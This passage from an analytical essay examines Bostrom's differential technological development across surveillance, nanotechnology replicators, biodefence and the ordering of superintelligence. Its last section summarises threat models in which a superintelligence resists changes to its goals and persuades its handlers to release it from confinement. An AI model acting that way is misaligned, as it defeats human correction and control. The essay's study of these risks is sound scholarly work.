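Bostrom does not say how he struck the balance. A supporter could argue that people who want to survive vastly outnumber those who want to destroy the world, so making everyone smarter would mostly add to defensive effort. This is persuasive for many crimes but less so for a replicator, since by Bostrom's account defence is harder and a single attacker could be enough. Defenders, however numerous, would have to succeed before any one attacker did. For the broad aids to count as protective, they must help with something attackers need less, such as large-scale cooperation. Bostrom hints at this with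 the word "collectively" but doesn't develop it.

Nielsen reports a similar disagreement about brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the nervous system to a machine and could be one form of intelligence augmentation. Some people tell him the devices are obviously defensive because they would strengthen human thinking. Others point out that companies or governments might use them to influence or dominate the people who wear them. He thinks the answer depends on choices designers make early, such as who owns the devices, how centralised and secure they are, and whether there are open-source versions.

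Bostrom's third kind of protection is peace, international cooperation and traditions that help democracies prosper, which he says are beneficial in almost all scenarios. These are not technologies, so strictly they fall outside a principle about the order in which technologies are developed. They still affect the sorting, because a technology that is safe when an accountable government controls it may not be safe when an unaccountable one does.

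### The rule for neutral developments

Many advances help both attackers and defenders. A faster way to read genes, for example, could speed up work on both vaccines and pathogens. If an advance helps both sides equally, Bostrom counts it as neutral for security, but it can still be worth having because it may help against natural hazards or bring benefits unrelated to security.

The meaning of "equally" is unclear here, and an advance that looks neutral can make the situation better or worse depending on how it helps. Suppose a weapon is ten years away and the defence against it is twenty years away, leaving a ten-year period of vulnerability. If an advance doubles the speed of both projects, the weapon arrives in five years and the defence in ten, so the period shrinks to five years. If the advance instead takes five years off each project, the weapon arrives in five years and the defence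 in fifteen, so the period is still ten years. In both cases the weapon arrives five years sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate a treaty.

Nielsen doubts neutrality for a different reason. He argues that an advance that favours neither attack nor defence still moves power within a society towards the people who control technology and away from those who do not. He also thinks the whole approach assumes that the cure for technology is more technology. Because a neutral advance can shift power in this way, a person with little influence over technology may have reasons to object to it, even if it is not dangerous in Bostrom's sense.

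Bostrom makes an exception to the rule for advances by countries "we identify as responsible". He considers these advances advantageous to the extent that they increase "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". He seems to reason that a country with a lead can build defences before its rivals can attack, and that a responsible country will not use its lead to attack others. The benefit lasts only until the rivals catch up.

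Under this exception, the sorting depends on who holds a technology as well as on what it does. The same laboratory technique could be advantageous in one country and presumably harmful in another, although Bostrom does not mention the harmful case. A list of dangerous and protective technologies would therefore have to name the countries involved.

Nearly every government considers itself responsible, so two rivals could both apply the exception. Each would then have a reason to speed up its own work and would see the other's work as a threat. Bostrom warns of this kind of race elsewhere in the paper, where he fears that states with nanotechnology would have strong incentives to keep building up their arsenals and, in a crisis, to strike first. He also recommends that security policy move gradually away from "seeking national security through unilateral strength" towards an integrated international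 system, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that favours "our" superiority.

A more defensible reading of the clause comes from Bostrom's discussion of preemptive force, where he hopes that most nations would be "responsible enough" to accept regulation of dangerous nanotechnology, together with thorough monitoring. On this reading, a country is responsible if it submits to the same limits and inspections as everyone else, whether or not it is an ally, and outsiders could check that it does. But Bostrom does not use this standard in the passage about neutral developments, where he contrasts responsible countries with "potential enemies".

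### Surveillance as protection and as threat

Surveillance is the hardest of Bostrom's broad aids to classify, because he describes it in the same paper as both a way to prevent one type of existential disaster and a possible cause of another.

He promotes better monitoring because he has doubts about bans, and monitoring would make them easier to enforce. If a technology needs only a small laboratory, monitoring might be the only way to find the laboratory. Monitoring might also reduce the need to keep knowledge secret. A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog gives the extreme example of a world where everyone and every gram of uranium is watched. Nobody there could secretly build an atomic bomb, so the plans could be public.

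In section 5.2 of the 2002 paper, Bostrom describes the danger of a world government that uses surveillance to stop progress permanently. He imagines that a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might establish such a government.

Surveillance may lower the chance of a fatal attack but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship, so its effect on total existential risk depends on the size of each change. Suppose, for illustration, that it lowers the chance of an attack from 10% to 6% and raises the chance of dictatorship from 2% to 5%. If the two disasters cannot both happen, the total risk falls from 12% to 11%. If the chance of dictatorship rises to 7% instead, the total risk rises to 13%.

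Bostrom gives no such figures, but he thinks a halt to progress is much less probable than sudden extinction, which favours surveillance. However, he made that judgement about a world with limited surveillance, which the policy would change. He also gives a substantial probability to futures in which an intolerant regime or a small group shapes a posthuman society to its own narrow values, and better surveillance could help there too.

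Bostrom concedes in the footnote about evil people and hammers that dictators could use surveillance. He says it seems important to aim for "two-way transparency", in which people can watch the agencies that watch them. The idea comes from David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* (1998). Brin expects tiny cameras and similar devices to spread whatever people decide, and he argues that citizens should respond by insisting on "reciprocal transparency", so that officials are as visible as everyone else. The Practical Ethics post concludes that police officers should expect someone to be able to record every moment of their time on duty.

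Nielsen finds it fascinating that Bostrom listed surveillance as a technology that reduces risk when so many people regard it as a tool of tyranny. He expects that "by default surveillance will increase risk, not decrease it". Still, in his 2023 notes he proposes what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", which he describes as speculative, and cites Brin's book as related work.

Bostrom's footnote only partly answers Nielsen. Both think surveillance needs some safeguard against the people who run it, and Brin's idea of two-way transparency would provide one if it worked. They disagree about what happens without that safeguard. Bostrom recommends pursuing surveillance as vigorously as possible, and he mentions two-way transparency as an aim but doesn't require it. If agencies get the cameras and the public never gets access to the agencies, his recommendation will have helped produce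 the situation Nielsen fears.

The comparison with a hammer also understates the problem. Others can stop a murderer with a hammer after he harms a few people, but a government with complete surveillance could remove the means of stopping it. Bostrom lists such a government among the causes of a permanent disaster for this reason, though he does not mention that scenario in the footnote.

It is also unclear how citizens could impose transparency on a government that refuses it. When an interviewer for Switch, an online journal at San José State University, asked Brin how reciprocal surveillance could reach people under totalitarian governments, he referred to a chapter of his book. He suggests there that rulers who feel threatened by foreign radio broadcasts would find the new media even more threatening. This is a reason to think that open communication weakens dictators. But a ruler who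 feels threatened by a medium will try to control it, and the most dangerous governments have the strongest motive to watch their citizens without being watched.

People who can watch officials also need a way to act on what they see. *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin's reply to a 2008 critique by the security commentator Bruce Schneier, starts from the claim that markets, science and democracy flourish to the extent that their participants are well informed. The argument is most convincing for countries that already have elections, courts and a free press. Elsewhere, a citizen who films a police officer may be arrested. Two-way transparency therefore relies on the democratic traditions that Bostrom lists separately, as non-technological aids.

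Bostrom could have dealt with much of this by applying his own principle within the field of surveillance. Tools that let the public inspect agencies, or that detect a particular threat without recording everyone's activities, could come first, and systems that give one authority a view of the whole population could come later or not at all. The 2019 passage is closer to this, because the protective technologies Bostrom names there are much narrower than "surveillance". They monitor disease outbreaks more efficiently or make secret weapons programmes easier to detect.

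### Missile shields and vaccines

Nielsen argues that the difficulty extends beyond surveillance. People often shorten the principle to a preference for defensive technologies over offensive ones, and he gives several examples that he thinks this rule cannot sort. In his experience, well-informed people tend to call a given example obvious but disagree about whether it is defensive or offensive.

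One example is the seemingly defensive shield against long-range missiles that President Reagan proposed for the United States, the "Star Wars" programme. During the Cold War, each side refrained from attacking partly because the other could retaliate. Many analysts argued that a shield would make the United States less vulnerable to retaliation, and so more able and more likely to strike first. The Soviet Union might then have acted rashly out of fear. If these analysts were right, the shield could have made nuclear war more likely.

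The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack requires weapons that can devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter that country from attacking. Nielsen says that how to classify this ability may depend on a country's institutions, its doctrine on the use of force, its relations with other countries, and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first.

It is harder to dispute that vaccines are protective, and Nielsen himself thinks that on balance they clearly reduce risk. But a government could deny a vaccine to a group it wanted to harm. It could also vaccinate its own population and then release the disease, so a vaccine developed within a biological weapons programme could be part of an attack. Nielsen mentions accounts of invaders who "supposedly" infected native populations with smallpox on purpose, relying on their own greater immunity.

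Nielsen also gives the example of geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. He says Bostrom's 2019 paper treats it as obviously offensive, while other people see it as a way to limit the harm from climate change. This example is less effective than the others because, in the passage Nielsen quotes, Bostrom advises against only those forms that "would empower random individuals" to alter the climate drastically on their own. One can accept that advice and still support research under international control.

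A defender of the principle can reply similarly to the other cases. The dispute over missile shields shows that "defensive" is a bad summary of Bostrom's principle, which concerns hazards and the order in which technologies arrive. Under maxipok, the question about a shield is whether building it would make an existential disaster more or less likely. Analysts who disagree about this are disagreeing about deterrence and Soviet behaviour, and evidence on those subjects could change their minds. Conditions on use can resolve some of the other cases. A vaccine that many countries can make is of little use for blackmail, so a funder could support a vaccine on the condition that its makers share it.

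This reply saves the principle but makes it harder to apply, because sorting technologies now requires predicting how rival governments will react, as well as looking at what the technologies do. Experts have often been bad at such predictions. According to Sandberg, Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet Union let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because officials saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it to design the stealth bomber.

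Sandberg thinks the overall effect of some technologies is fairly obvious in advance. He expects solar power to be roughly positive and a new, long-lived environmental poison to be roughly negative. People can anticipate a danger more easily when it follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Dangers are also easier to anticipate when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. Sandberg adds that people often disagree less about what makes something safer than about whether it is good overall.

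These conditions fit Bostrom's simplest examples well. The danger of a self-replicating machine that feeds on organic matter and the value of a better pathogen sensor both come from the technology itself. The conditions fit missile shields and surveillance poorly, because their effects depend mostly on how people respond. Nielsen similarly finds that existing technologies are often reasonably easy to judge, and he gives improvements in aircraft safety and fire-resistant building materials as clear cases of reducing risk. But he points out that the principle is supposed to guide long-term investment in new technologies, where the answer is often very complicated.

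In his 2019 list, Bostrom partly allows for this uncertainty by giving three levels of advice. He tells people not to work on biological weapons, to "think twice" before accelerating technologies that enable them, such as DNA synthesis machines, and to boost technologies that are "predominantly protective". The word "predominantly" implies that a protective technology may do some harm. The middle level reflects the uncertainty better than a sharp division into two groups would, although "think twice" gives funders little guidance on what to decide.

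Mistakes in sorting matter because funders now use the labels to decide what to support. Nielsen worries that funders who support work in the name of the principle may create more problems than they solve. Sandberg sees an advantage in having many funders, since a good protective project needs the support of only one. But a harmful project that looks protective also needs only one. If ten funders judge such a project independently, each with a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one will fund it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Sandberg recognises this danger for risky technologies in general and recommends that people coordinate or at least pool their information. Funders who compare assessments before committing money could catch some mistakes that a single funder would miss. Nielsen wants independent evaluators from diverse backgrounds to reassess the work regularly,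 and wonders whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could help.

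## Putting defence first in nanotechnology and biotechnology

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom applies differential technological development to two fields, nanotechnology and biotechnology, and gives each one sentence. Most of his reasons come earlier, where he describes how each technology might cause a sudden extinction.

### Why deliberate misuse heads the list

Bostrom ranks deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among "bangs", nuclear war second, an engineered virus fifth and a nanotechnological accident sixth.

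Bostrom ranks nanotechnology accidents well below deliberate misuse because safe designs could prevent most accidents, but a saboteur would leave the safeguards out. He does not explain why he ranks misuse above nuclear war. His descriptions suggest the reason may be that one malicious person with mature nanotechnology might be able to destroy the whole biosphere, whereas only states can fight an all-out nuclear war, and some people might survive it.

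Specialists had come to a similar view of accidents. According to the Foresight Institute's *Atomically Precise Manufacturing as the Future of Nanotechnology*, Eric Drexler and others realised within several years of his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that self-replicating assemblers were unnecessary. They expected "nanofactories" to do the same work more simply, and they thought deliberate misuse was a much greater danger than runaway "grey goo". If they were right, an industry could deliver the benefits of nanotechnology without building machines that replicate in the open. Such a machine would be a weapon that someone had to make deliberately, and governments could ban it without banning the industry.

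### Whether attack is easier than defence

Bostrom expects replicators to be developed before the defence against them, a global "immune system" of machines that could find and destroy them. He cites Drexler for the idea of such a shield but does not compare the two engineering problems in detail. His forecast is plausible because the defence is much harder to build. It must cover the planet, recognise new designs and leave ordinary living things alone, while an attacker needs only one design that works in one place.

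Bostrom cites a paper that makes the defenders' position look better, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). In a first attempt to quantify the problem, Freitas estimated that the simplest replicator able to feed on living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of one such machine could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

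Distance and heat would both slow replicators. Drifting on the wind from a single site, they would need weeks to reach the whole planet, although an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut that to about 40 minutes. Heat is harder to avoid, because machines that work fast give off a lot of it. Freitas calculated that replicators growing slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to finish consuming the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter and be detected sooner. He concluded that vigilant monitoring could catch every case he examined early enough for an effective defence.

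Freitas also identified three advantages that defenders would have while the replicators were still multiplying. Defenders can build their machines in advance. Their machines can concentrate on attacking, while the replicators have to copy themselves and hide at the same time. Destroying a complicated machine usually takes less material and energy than building one. But once the replicators stop copying themselves and begin to destroy, only the first advantage remains in full.

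Freitas's example of replicators that float in the air and block sunlight shows how little time there might be to respond. Existing instruments could detect the machines once they had dimmed the sun by 1%, but the sky would be completely dark about three and a half hours later. He proposed sweeping the air with a planet-wide net carried by non-replicating robots launched from a million sites. The net would have to cope with spores and dust, and he estimated how many replicators might slip through it inside insects and birds.

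These calculations weaken the claim that defence is hopelessly difficult, but they strengthen the case for having it ready first, because nobody could design, build and distribute such a net in three and a half hours. The estimates also concern offensive and defensive machines that nobody has built, so they are better evidence about physical limits than about who would win.

Freitas recommended an international moratorium on experiments with non-biological machines that forage and replicate on their own, satellites to monitor the Earth for unexplained heat, and a long research programme on countermeasures. He was proposing to hold back one technology and speed up others two years before Bostrom's paper appeared. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he and Ralph Merkle argue that attempts to block molecular nanotechnology would fail, and would mainly slow the responsible groups that might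 otherwise develop defences. Their argument is compatible with a narrow moratorium on free-living replicators, because building defences does not require them.

### The period of vulnerability

Bostrom predicts a "period of vulnerability" in which replicators are possible and no adequate defence is in place. A simple model shows why its length matters. Suppose that attack becomes possible in year 20 and the defence is ready in year 30. In between, disaster strikes at a steady rate of 0.05 a year, which amounts to a chance of about 5% in any single year. The probability of a disaster before the defence arrives is

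P = 1 − e^(−rate × years) = 1 − e^(−0.05 × 10) ≈ 0.39,

where e is about 2.718. The formula works like the earlier calculation for a leaky ban, except that it compounds the risk continuously instead of once a year. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Change | Attack possible | Defence ready | Gap | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 years | 39% |
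| Defence four years sooner | Year 20 | Year 26 | 6 years | 26% |
| Attack four years later | Year 24 | Year 30 | 6 years | 26% |
| Both of these changes | Year 24 | Year 26 | 2 years | 10% |
| Everything four years later | Year 24 | Year 34 | 10 years | 39% |

In this model, speeding up the defence and delaying the attack are equally useful, because only the time between their arrivals matters. Slowing the whole field by four years postpones the danger without reducing it.

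A policymaker could also lower the yearly rate. If strict limits on who may use the technology halved it to 0.025, the risk over the ten-year gap would be about 22%. In discussing how to estimate the danger, Bostrom asks how much harder it is to design a foolproof immune system than a replicator that can survive in nature, which affects the length of the gap. He also asks how long regulation could keep assemblers inside sealed, tamper-proof laboratories, which affects the rate. He answers neither question, but he suggests that superintelligence could shorten the gap.

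The model's most doubtful assumption is that the rate is steady. If it instead climbs evenly from zero in year 20 to 0.10 in year 30, as more groups acquire the technology, the total risk is still 39%, but the two remedies no longer reduce it equally. Finishing the defence four years early removes the years of highest risk and cuts the total to about 16%. Delaying the first possible attack by four years, while the knowledge goes on spreading, removes only the years of lowest risk and leaves a total of about 34%. A delay helps as much as an early defence only if it also holds back the spread of knowledge.

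The model also treats the two dates as independent, although the same research on assemblers would probably bring both closer. It leaves out the benefits lost by delaying useful products, and it assumes that the defence works perfectly from the day it is ready. If instead a 1% yearly risk of disaster remained with the defence in place, fifty years of it would be as dangerous as the original ten-year gap.

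### The arms race that could remain

Bostrom thinks that even if defences arrive before terrorists or suicidal regimes can obtain replicators, states with nanotechnology might still destroy one another in an arms race. He takes this argument from Mark Gubrud, whose conference paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* distinguishes two kinds of instability. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis is unstable if a country can gain one by moving first.

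Gubrud believes that nuclear weapons eventually produced a stalemate but that self-replicating factories would not. He supposes that such factories might double in number every fifteen minutes, in which case a country that started half an hour late would have a quarter as many as its rival. He thinks a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. A complete build-up might take as little as a day, so governments would have almost no time to negotiate and a strong reason to start early.

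Gubrud also expects a crisis to be dangerous because rival fleets of small machines would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, where neither country can keep the other out. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, before any warning could arrive. The Cold War was more stable partly because missile submarines could hide, but he thinks vast numbers of tiny sensors would find them.

Defences could make this rivalry worse. Gubrud describes how nanotechnology might let a country dig deep shelters for its whole population and build enough interceptors to stop a limited nuclear attack. Rivals might then fear that the country believed it could win a nuclear war, and might enlarge their own arsenals, perhaps to hundreds of thousands of warheads. The objection to missile shields therefore applies here too. A shield against a terrorist's replicators need not threaten anyone, but the factories that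 build it could presumably also build interceptors.

Gubrud's scenario depends on very fast doubling, and he concedes that early systems would be slower and would need special facilities and materials. With a doubling time of weeks, inspectors and diplomats would have time to react. He also doubts that any country would gain a decisive lead, since he expects several to develop the technology at roughly the same time. If he is right, Bostrom's exception for neutral advances by "responsible" countries has little value, because their superiority would last a few years at most. Bostrom accepts that foreseeing the danger may not prevent it, since people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway.

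### Where nanotechnology stands in 2026

Nobody has built a molecular assembler or a replicator. In 2003, Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology said there was "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, perhaps within ten years (The Kurzweil Library, *Molecular Manufacturing*, 2003). It had not arrived by 2013, and the three decades end in 2033.

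The closest experiments are in mechanosynthesis, in which researchers use a tool to push molecules into chemical reactions at chosen positions. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* reports that researchers have removed selected hydrogen and silicon atoms from surfaces, placed carbon fragments where they wanted them and joined carbon atoms by repeated mechanical steps, but that these experiments "do not constitute a molecular assembler".

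Future Timeline (2026) reports the most recent step, by CBN Nano Technologies. The company's tool carries two carbon atoms as part of its own structure. When the tool touches a prepared spot on a silicon surface, the carbon bonds to the silicon and stays there when the tool withdraws. Sceptics used to argue that a true assembler was impossible, and this method appears to get around their objection because it doesn't pick up an atom and drop it somewhere else.

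The result needs independent confirmation. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an anonymous newsletter, points out that it comes from a single group's preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, and that the experiments took place in an ultra-high vacuum. Freitas and Merkle, who have spent more than two decades on the theory, are members of the group, so their endorsement is not an outside check. Even if other laboratories repeat the result, placing carbon on silicon in a vacuum is a long way from building a machine that can gather its own materials from soil and copy itself.

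The military predictions have not come true either. In *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, Kosal reports claims that nanotechnology could change the balance of power more radically than nuclear weapons did, but finds that the promised new class of weapons "remains to be realized".

In the model's terms, year 20 has not arrived and no shield exists. We therefore cannot tell from the record whether Bostrom was right that attack will be easier than defence. The record does count against treating the danger as imminent, as some people did around 2000. A useful warning sign would be governments seeing that self-replicating manufacturing could be achieved with perhaps five years of effort, which is when Gubrud expects a race to begin. Until then, Freitas's cheaper proposals, such as computer simulations of threats and countermeasures, are easier to justify than building a global defence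 against a machine whose design nobody knows.

### What to speed up and what to delay in biotechnology

Pathogens already exist, and nature produces new ones. Bostrom therefore calls for many protective technologies at once. He would delay "as much as possible" both biological warfare agents and their vectors, the means of carrying them to victims.

The five protective technologies on his list work in different ways, and some depend much more than others on knowing the threat in advance.

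| Technology | How it protects | Whether it depends on knowing the pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Prepare the body before infection | Usually |
| Antibacterial and antiviral drugs | Treat or prevent illness | Partly, since some work against many pathogens |
| Protective gear | Keeps the pathogen away from the body | Hardly at all |
| Sensors | Find the pathogen in the surroundings | Usually |
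| Diagnostics | Show who has the infection | Usually |

This matters for an engineered disease, because the attacker chooses the pathogen and defenders may not identify it until people fall ill. Protective gear and broadly effective drugs could help in the first weeks, while scientists work on a vaccine. None of the five replaces the others.

Sandberg uses history to show how much the order in which technologies arrive can matter. Chinese writers documented inoculation against smallpox in 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks developing them first would have prevented the massive epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. The example is speculative, but it shows that a protective technology can lag behind a danger by accident.

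Bostrom also supports these protections because measures against an engineered pandemic would help against natural pandemics and smaller outbreaks. He thinks such measures, including rehearsals of emergency quarantine, would probably be worth the money even if one ignored existential risk. He suggests that travel, trade in food and city life may have made a natural pandemic more likely than ever before. Biological defence can therefore be worth funding even if nobody ever uses a biological weapon, while a shield against replicators would have far fewer other uses.

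### The mousepox result

Bostrom writes that better vaccines are coming but that "there is no guarantee that defense will always keep pace with offense". As evidence, he cites an Australian accident, reported in 2001, in which an altered mousepox virus killed half of the vaccinated mice.

Scientists already had a vaccine against ordinary mousepox, so in this case the defence had come first. A change in the virus then made the vaccine much less effective, although nobody was trying to defeat it. An attacker who did try might weaken a vaccine's protection even more, and stocks of existing vaccines might protect people less than officials expect.

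The experiment doesn't settle the question, however. It involved one virus in one species, and the vaccine still saved half of the animals that received it. It also didn't show how long scientists would need to develop a better vaccine, which determines how long a period of vulnerability lasts. Bostrom's argument requires only that defence can fall behind, and the experiment supports that well.

### Whether biological defence has gained on attack

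Vaccine development and pathogen detection have become much faster since 2002. Health officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 less than two weeks later. Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete large trials eleven months after that, in December 2020. By comparison, scientists did not identify the virus that causes AIDS until 1983, two years after doctors first described the disease.

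Eleven months was very quick for a new vaccine, but about one and a half million people had died by official counts before the first authorisation. The virus also kept changing. Scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and Britain approved the first vaccine adapted to it in August 2022, by which time newer variants had largely replaced the one it targeted. The original vaccines still gave good protection against severe illness. As in the mousepox result, a change in the virus weakened an existing defence without making it useless.

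Sandberg describes several ways to reduce the remaining delay. Researchers could develop universal vaccines that work against a whole class of pathogens, so that they would not have to start again with each new one. Companies that make DNA to order could improve their screening of customers' requests, which he says relies heavily on comparison with lists of known pathogens and needs to become more sophisticated. Desktop machines that make DNA will require further safeguards, because customers could use them to bypass the companies. For modified organisms that might escape, he mentions work on genetic containment and on reversing unwanted changes.

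Sandberg expects AI and laboratory automation to make dangerous biological work accessible to far more people. He also notes that the treaty against biological weapons lacks enforcement, unlike the one against chemical weapons. For now, a strong taboo and general political agreement seem to be limiting the spread of biological weapons. Bostrom's advice to delay these weapons has therefore had some success, but that success depends more on attitudes than on inspection.

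Defence has clearly become faster, but it is harder to say whether it has gained on attack, because nobody has a reliable measure of how quickly hostile groups could develop a weapon. The pandemic tested the response to a virus that no one had designed to get past vaccines and sensors. Defenders are probably better prepared than in 2002 for a disease that resembles a natural one, but it is uncertain how well they could counter a deliberate attack.

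### What each case asks of a policymaker

Bostrom advises that many independent powers should not have the offensive capability of nanotechnology until the defence is in place. He allows for the possibility that one or a few powers will have it first. A policymaker's task would be to keep it from spreading to many powers too soon, and to use the time gained to build the defence. Success would be easy to define, since it would depend on whether the defence is in place when the technology spreads.

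A shield's effectiveness would be hard to verify, though. The surest way to test a shield is to attack it with replicators, which somebody would have to build. Simulations would avoid building them, but can include only designs the defenders have thought of.

Unlike nanotechnology, biotechnology has no single weapon to wait for and no single defence that would end the danger. Bostrom asks governments to promote defensive work while delaying dangerous work for as long as the threat lasts. They would do this mostly through annual budgets, research rules and treaties. They can begin immediately, measure how long a vaccine takes to develop and try to shorten that time. But some dangerous knowledge is already public, and the same laboratories often do both kinds of work.

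Sandberg lists conditions under which technology tends to solve a problem, and they help to explain why the biological case is easier to act on. The technology should act directly on the problem's cause, people should be able to judge the result by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and researchers should be improving an existing technical core. Vaccines usually meet all three. A nanotechnological shield might meet the first, but it has no existing core to improve.

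A defence can still be deployed before a threat spreads if the threat is well understood. Sandberg's clearest example is computer security. Powerful quantum computers could break nearly all current encryption, and organisations including Google and the US National Security Agency are racing to adopt resistant methods before such machines exist. They can do this because they know what the attack would look like and can write the defence with today's tools, neither of which is true of replicators.

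The two fields also affect each other. Bostrom thinks nanomedicine might eventually end worries about biological weapons, but he notes that nanotechnology has its own hazards. Speeding up nanotechnology to protect people from disease might bring the replicator problem closer, while delaying it might prolong the biological danger. His advice for each field is clear enough, but he gives no rule for weighing one against the other beyond the general aim of making an existential disaster less likely.

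## The 2002 case for reaching superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom thought that reaching superintelligence before nanotechnology was one way to get a defence against replicators sooner. This is a surprising use of his principle, because he also counts superintelligence among the technologies that could end human history.

### Why a dangerous technology might come early

Bostrom ranks badly programmed superintelligence fourth among his "bangs", one place above an engineered virus. In his example, the programmers accidentally make a minor goal the supreme one and then ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem. It converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked the question.

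Superintelligence appears again among the "shrieks". A flawed superintelligence might take over and impose the wrong goals, or a small group might control the first one and shape the world around the group's values. Bostrom worried about a single mind so far ahead of everyone else that nobody could correct it. He thought a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability was extremely unlikely.

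*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) explains why correction would be hard. To Bostrom, getting from human-level AI to superintelligence looked much easier than reaching human-level AI, so the last stage might take days instead of years. A superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips would resist any attempt to change that goal. Keeping it on an isolated computer and letting it communicate only by text might not help, since it might persuade its handlers to release it.

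He still recommends reaching superintelligence early, and his argument has three premises:

1. People will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever they do.
2. Superintelligence would reduce other risks. It could advise on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology so much that the period of vulnerability would be shorter.
3. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence.

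Bostrom gives a fuller version of the argument in his 2003 paper. If superintelligence is feasible, he writes, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so people will probably have to take "the gamble of superintelligence" one day. If they take that gamble before developing nanotechnology and it goes well, the superintelligence can help them avoid the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism, along with many other risks. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive its risks and then face those of superintelligence. He concludes that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

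In the 2003 paper, Bostrom predicts that the first superintelligence would quickly develop mature molecular manufacturing, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. The two orders therefore differ mainly in whether the human governments in charge when nanotechnology arrives have a superintelligence to help them.

Bostrom's claim that people cannot avoid superintelligence extends his argument about bans and has the same weakness. Grace's and Nielsen's cases of restraint suggest that people can hold back a profitable technology for a long time. In 2002 Bostrom says that people will have to face the dangers "no matter what", but in 2003 he is more cautious and says "probably".

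Bostrom gives no reason for the claim that nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. One plausible reason is that the danger comes from the machine's goals, and better manufacturing does not help anyone choose them. Nanotechnology might even increase the danger. Bostrom lists very powerful computers among the products of molecular manufacturing, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, includes the argument that more computing power lets people build machine intelligence with less understanding of how it works.

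### The two orders in numbers

Bostrom does not put probabilities on the two orders, but invented ones show how the argument works. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of existential disaster whenever it arrives. Nanotechnology carries a 10% risk if people face it alone, and 1% if a superintelligence is there to help. To avoid disaster, people have to get through both transitions, so the total risk is one minus the product of the two chances of success:

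Superintelligence first: 1 − (0.80 × 0.99) = 0.208, or about 21%

Nanotechnology first: 1 − (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.28, or 28%

Reaching superintelligence first lowers the total risk by about seven percentage points. Bostrom's ranking of bangs would make the difference larger, since he puts deliberate misuse of nanotechnology above badly programmed superintelligence. If nanotechnology carries the 20% risk and superintelligence 10%, the total is still 28% with nanotechnology first but only 11% with superintelligence first.

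Both totals include the same 0.80 chance of surviving superintelligence, so that figure has no effect on which order is better. If the risk from superintelligence were 90%, the total risk would be 90.1% with superintelligence first and 91% with nanotechnology first, and the argument would still favour building superintelligence as soon as possible. By this reasoning, no amount of danger is a reason to postpone superintelligence, as long as the danger is the same whenever it arrives.

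That condition is doubtful. If superintelligence comes first, people have less time to work out how to build it safely, so it may be riskier if it arrives early than if it arrives late. In the table, the risk from late superintelligence stays at 20% while the risk from early superintelligence rises.

| Risk from superintelligence if it comes first | Total risk, superintelligence first | Total risk, nanotechnology first |
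|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 28% |
| 25% | 26% | 28% |
| 27% | 28% | 28% |
| 35% | 36% | 28% |

Waiting becomes the better choice when the risk from early superintelligence exceeds about 27%, because 1 − (0.72 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.27. If early superintelligence carries a 20% risk, waiting is better whenever the extra time would cut that risk below 12%, since 0.90 × 0.88 equals 0.80 × 0.99.

These thresholds depend on how much danger superintelligence would remove. Bostrom expected it to help with many hazards besides nanotechnology, which strengthens the case for developing it early. If all of them together carried a 20% risk without superintelligence and 1% with it, early superintelligence could carry a risk of up to about 35% and still be the better choice.

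Bostrom's argument therefore assumes that the risk from superintelligence depends little or not at all on how long people have to prepare. He does not state or defend this assumption, and parts of the 2003 paper count against it. He writes that humanity's entire future may depend on how people choose the machine's top goal. He recommends friendliness, but says people need to consider further how to understand it and build it in. More time would normally help researchers with an unsolved problem, especially if the final stage might last only days and leave no time for repairs.

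The phrase "with great care" may be his answer. But care takes time, and he does not say how much delay it would justify. If developers need ten more years to be careful, "as soon as possible" could mean ten years after someone could first build a superintelligence.

Bostrom does give one reason why less preparation might be enough. People would not have to define every goal in detail, because they could ask the superintelligence to work out what they really meant, which could prevent disasters caused by careless wording. However, the superintelligence would first have to want to carry out their real intentions, and nobody had worked out how to build that motivation.

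Waiting might not help either, since people might not use the extra years to work on the problem, and more powerful computers might meanwhile allow less careful groups to build a superintelligence. A defender of the 2002 advice could argue that these effects cancel out the benefit of preparation, but that is an empirical claim about how people would use the time, and Bostrom offers no evidence for it. He changed his advice on timing in the 2014 book.

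The calculation also counts only existential disasters. It leaves out people who would die waiting for the medical benefits of superintelligence. Their interests are central to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

### Whether superintelligence would help attackers more

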